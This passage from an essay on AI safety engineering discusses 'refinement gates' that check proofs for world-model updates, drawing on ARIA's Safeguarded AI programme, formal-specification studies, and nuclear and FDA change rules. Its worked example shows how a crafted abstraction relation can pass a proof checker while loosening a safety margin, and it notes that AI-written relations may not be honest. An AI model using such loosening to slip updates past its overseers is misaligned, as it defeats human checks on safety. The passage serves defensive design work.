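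The reviewers in that study had plain descriptions to compare with the formal text. People do much worse when they have to work out what a formula permits. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a formal specification guaranteed that a team of robots would win a simple game of capture the flag. Each question had three possible answers, and participants were right 45% of the time on average. They did well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. The same mistake in a refinement gate can let a dangerous update through.

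Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Professional reviewers with more time might do better, but an abstraction relation, which connects two models, is probably no easier to read than the formulas in the experiment.

### ARIA's change of plan

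In May 2026 Ammann published *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis for the ARIA programme under the old title. Ammann starts from the observation that AI agents now produce in an hour as much code as once took a team months, while verification hasn't kept pace. At that speed, people can't read every patch. The new plan includes a database with "proof-aware writes", which can refuse a change that comes without a proof. Any theorem in the database is then true if the proof checker and its axioms are right. A refinement gate would be a special case, in which the change is a new world model and the proof shows that it refines the old one.

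Ammann notes that as such proofs multiply, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people need to audit these carefully. The programme's goals include tools that help them by bringing up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. An AI agent can freely write an abstraction relation that the database classifies as part of the proof, but a person has to audit one classified as an assumption.

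ARIA also dropped the programme's machine-learning strand, which was to train specialised AI systems to build world models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models now seemed likely to gain many of these abilities by default. The £18 million set aside for the strand went to tools instead. The AI systems that write relations will therefore probably come from outside the programme. ARIA can't rely on having trained them to write honest relations, so the tools have to enforce any rules.

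The first applications may do little to test this. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, eight new projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Software usually has outputs that both models must agree on, which limits the harm a loose relation can do. The problem is more serious for models of power grids or robots, which are later goals in the 2026 thesis.

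### Checking that a label means what people meant

An auditor who can read a specification still has to decide whether it is the right one. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can ultimately settle this, because the user's intent isn't written down anywhere else. But automatic measures can help. A specification should accept correct behaviour and reject incorrect behaviour, which Lahiri calls soundness and completeness respectively. Developers can estimate both from known correct outputs and altered ones before anyone writes the program.

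Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Automatic tests found the gap, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it.

Examples also make it easier to consult users. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs and asks the user about inputs for which their outputs differ. If the task is to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" eliminates every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a small study of 15 professional developers, which used short benchmark problems, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

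A similar tool could help with abstraction relations. If two candidate relations assign different distances to a tile, the tool could show the workers that tile and ask whether someone standing there is far enough away.

Lahiri lists "change intent" as an unsolved problem. When people ask for a change to an existing program, they also intend some parts to stay the same, but they rarely say which. Every world-model update has this problem. An engineer who asks for a sensor to be recalibrated wants the readings to change, but not the distance that counts as safe.

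### Treating changes to safety labels as amendments

The gate could store the safety labels, and the mapping from the model's states to those labels, as part of the specification. Any change to the labels or the mapping would then be an amendment, which the specification's owners must approve. Every other change would pass automatically if the checker accepted the start, step and safety-preservation obligations. This rule is an inference from the work described here, and none of the sources proposes it.

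For the arm, the label is "safe if the distance is at least two metres", and the mapping turns each reading or tile into a distance. An update that changes only where people can start or how they can move would need no approval. Neither would one that adds a variable the mapping ignores, such as the calibration flag when the distance still depends only on $x$. The flag-dependent map would go to the owners because it makes the distance depend on the flag. A new kind of sensor would always go to them because its states have no mapping yet, but one approval would cover later updates that use the same states.

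US nuclear regulation makes a similar division. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), lets the operator of a nuclear plant make many changes without asking the regulator. But the operator needs a licence amendment to depart from the method of evaluation in the plant's safety analysis, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. So an operator may be able to replace a pump without an amendment, but not to switch to an unapproved method of calculating whether the pump is adequate. The operator must also keep written reasons for each change made without an amendment, and a refinement gate could keep a similar record.

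### An honest correction and a disguised loosening

To test the rule, suppose the confined half-metre model is now in force, so $x$ stays between 4 and 11 and a reading is safe when $x \geq 4$. Two engineers each propose an update on the grounds that the sensor is wrong by half a metre. The first is right and the second is not:

| | Honest correction | Disguised loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the sensor | It reads half a metre too high | It reads half a metre too low |
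| Safe readings after the update | $x \geq 5$ | $x \geq 3$ |
| Lowest reading in the new model | 4 | 3 |
| Gate without the amendment rule | Rejects the update | Accepts the update |
| Gate with the amendment rule | Sends it to the owners | Sends it to the owners |

In the honest correction, a reading of 4 means a distance of 1.5 to 2 metres, which is dangerous, although the old model labelled it safe. The obvious relation pairs each reading with itself, so safety preservation fails when it pairs the old reading 4, labelled safe, with the new reading 4, which is unsafe. No other relation would work, because the corrected model can reach an unsafe state. The gate should refuse a safety certificate, but if it does nothing else, the arm keeps running on a model known to be wrong.

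In the disguised loosening, the engineer lets $x$ fall to 3 and adds one pair to the relation, matching the new reading 3 with the old reading 4. When the new model steps from 4 to 3, the old model stays at 4. The new model labels 3 as safe, so all three obligations hold. The gate accepts the update, and a person can now stand 1.5 metres from the arm even though the specification still requires two metres.

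So without the amendment rule, the gate blocks the true correction and accepts the false one. Both updates shift the mapping by half a metre and differ only in direction, so the checker can't determine which engineer is right, but the owners can with a tape measure.

But the honest correction shouldn't wait for approval. If an update only removes states from the safe set, the stricter labels can take effect at once, because any model that stays within the smaller set also stays within the larger one. The old certificate then lapses, and the developers stop the arm or hand over to a backup until they have a new proof. If the correction turns out to be mistaken, the owners can reverse it, and the workshop has lost some working time. An update that adds states to the safe set has to wait for approval. The nuclear rule's exception for conservative results follows much the same reasoning.

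### Delay, unreadable relations and disputed hazards

One objection to requiring approval is that engineers may put off regular sensor recalibration if they have to wait for a committee each time. An arrangement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medical devices could help. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can use such a plan to get changes to AI-enabled devices approved in advance. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and what their effects will be (Federal Register, 2024). The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each modification the plan covers.

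The owners of the arm's labels could likewise approve a calibration procedure in advance. For example, they might allow a shift of up to 10 centimetres if an engineer confirms it with a tape measure at five marked spots. The limit should apply to the total shift from the original calibration, because small shifts add up over many updates.

Under the amendment rule, the owners don't have to read the relation. This matters because they may not be able to, and the results of Siu and colleagues suggest that many experts couldn't either. Instead, the gate can list the states whose labels would change. In the example, each list has one entry. The honest correction makes a reading of 4 unsafe, and the disguised loosening makes a reading of 3 safe. People tend to approve whatever is on the page, so the gate could require the owners to classify each situation before it shows them the proposed label.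 For a model with millions of states, they would see only a sample, which might miss the dangerous ones.

Disputes over what is relevant to safety are harder to settle. Suppose a new model keeps $x$ between 4 and 11 but lets the person go from 11 to 4 in a single step. No label or mapping changes. A relation that pairs every reading in that range with every other meets all three obligations, because the old model can stay where it is. The update therefore passes automatically, even though the arm may not be able to brake in time. The proposer could argue that speed was never part of the specification, but a person who works next to the arm might reasonably disagree.

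The nuclear rule covers this sort of case by also requiring the operator to get an amendment if a change could create a type of accident that is not in the existing analysis. A refinement gate could require the proposer to sign a statement that an update creates no new type of accident. But no proof checker can confirm this, and a cautious proposer might send almost every update to the owners, which would bring back the delay.

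The owners may also disagree about which hazards deserve a label. Ammann treats this as an open research problem and mentions formal bargaining methods as one way to combine people's preferences. Until it is solved, the workshop could let anyone who works near the arm propose a new label, and treat each proposal as an amendment. The rule would cover sudden jumps only if someone thought to propose a label for the speed of approach.
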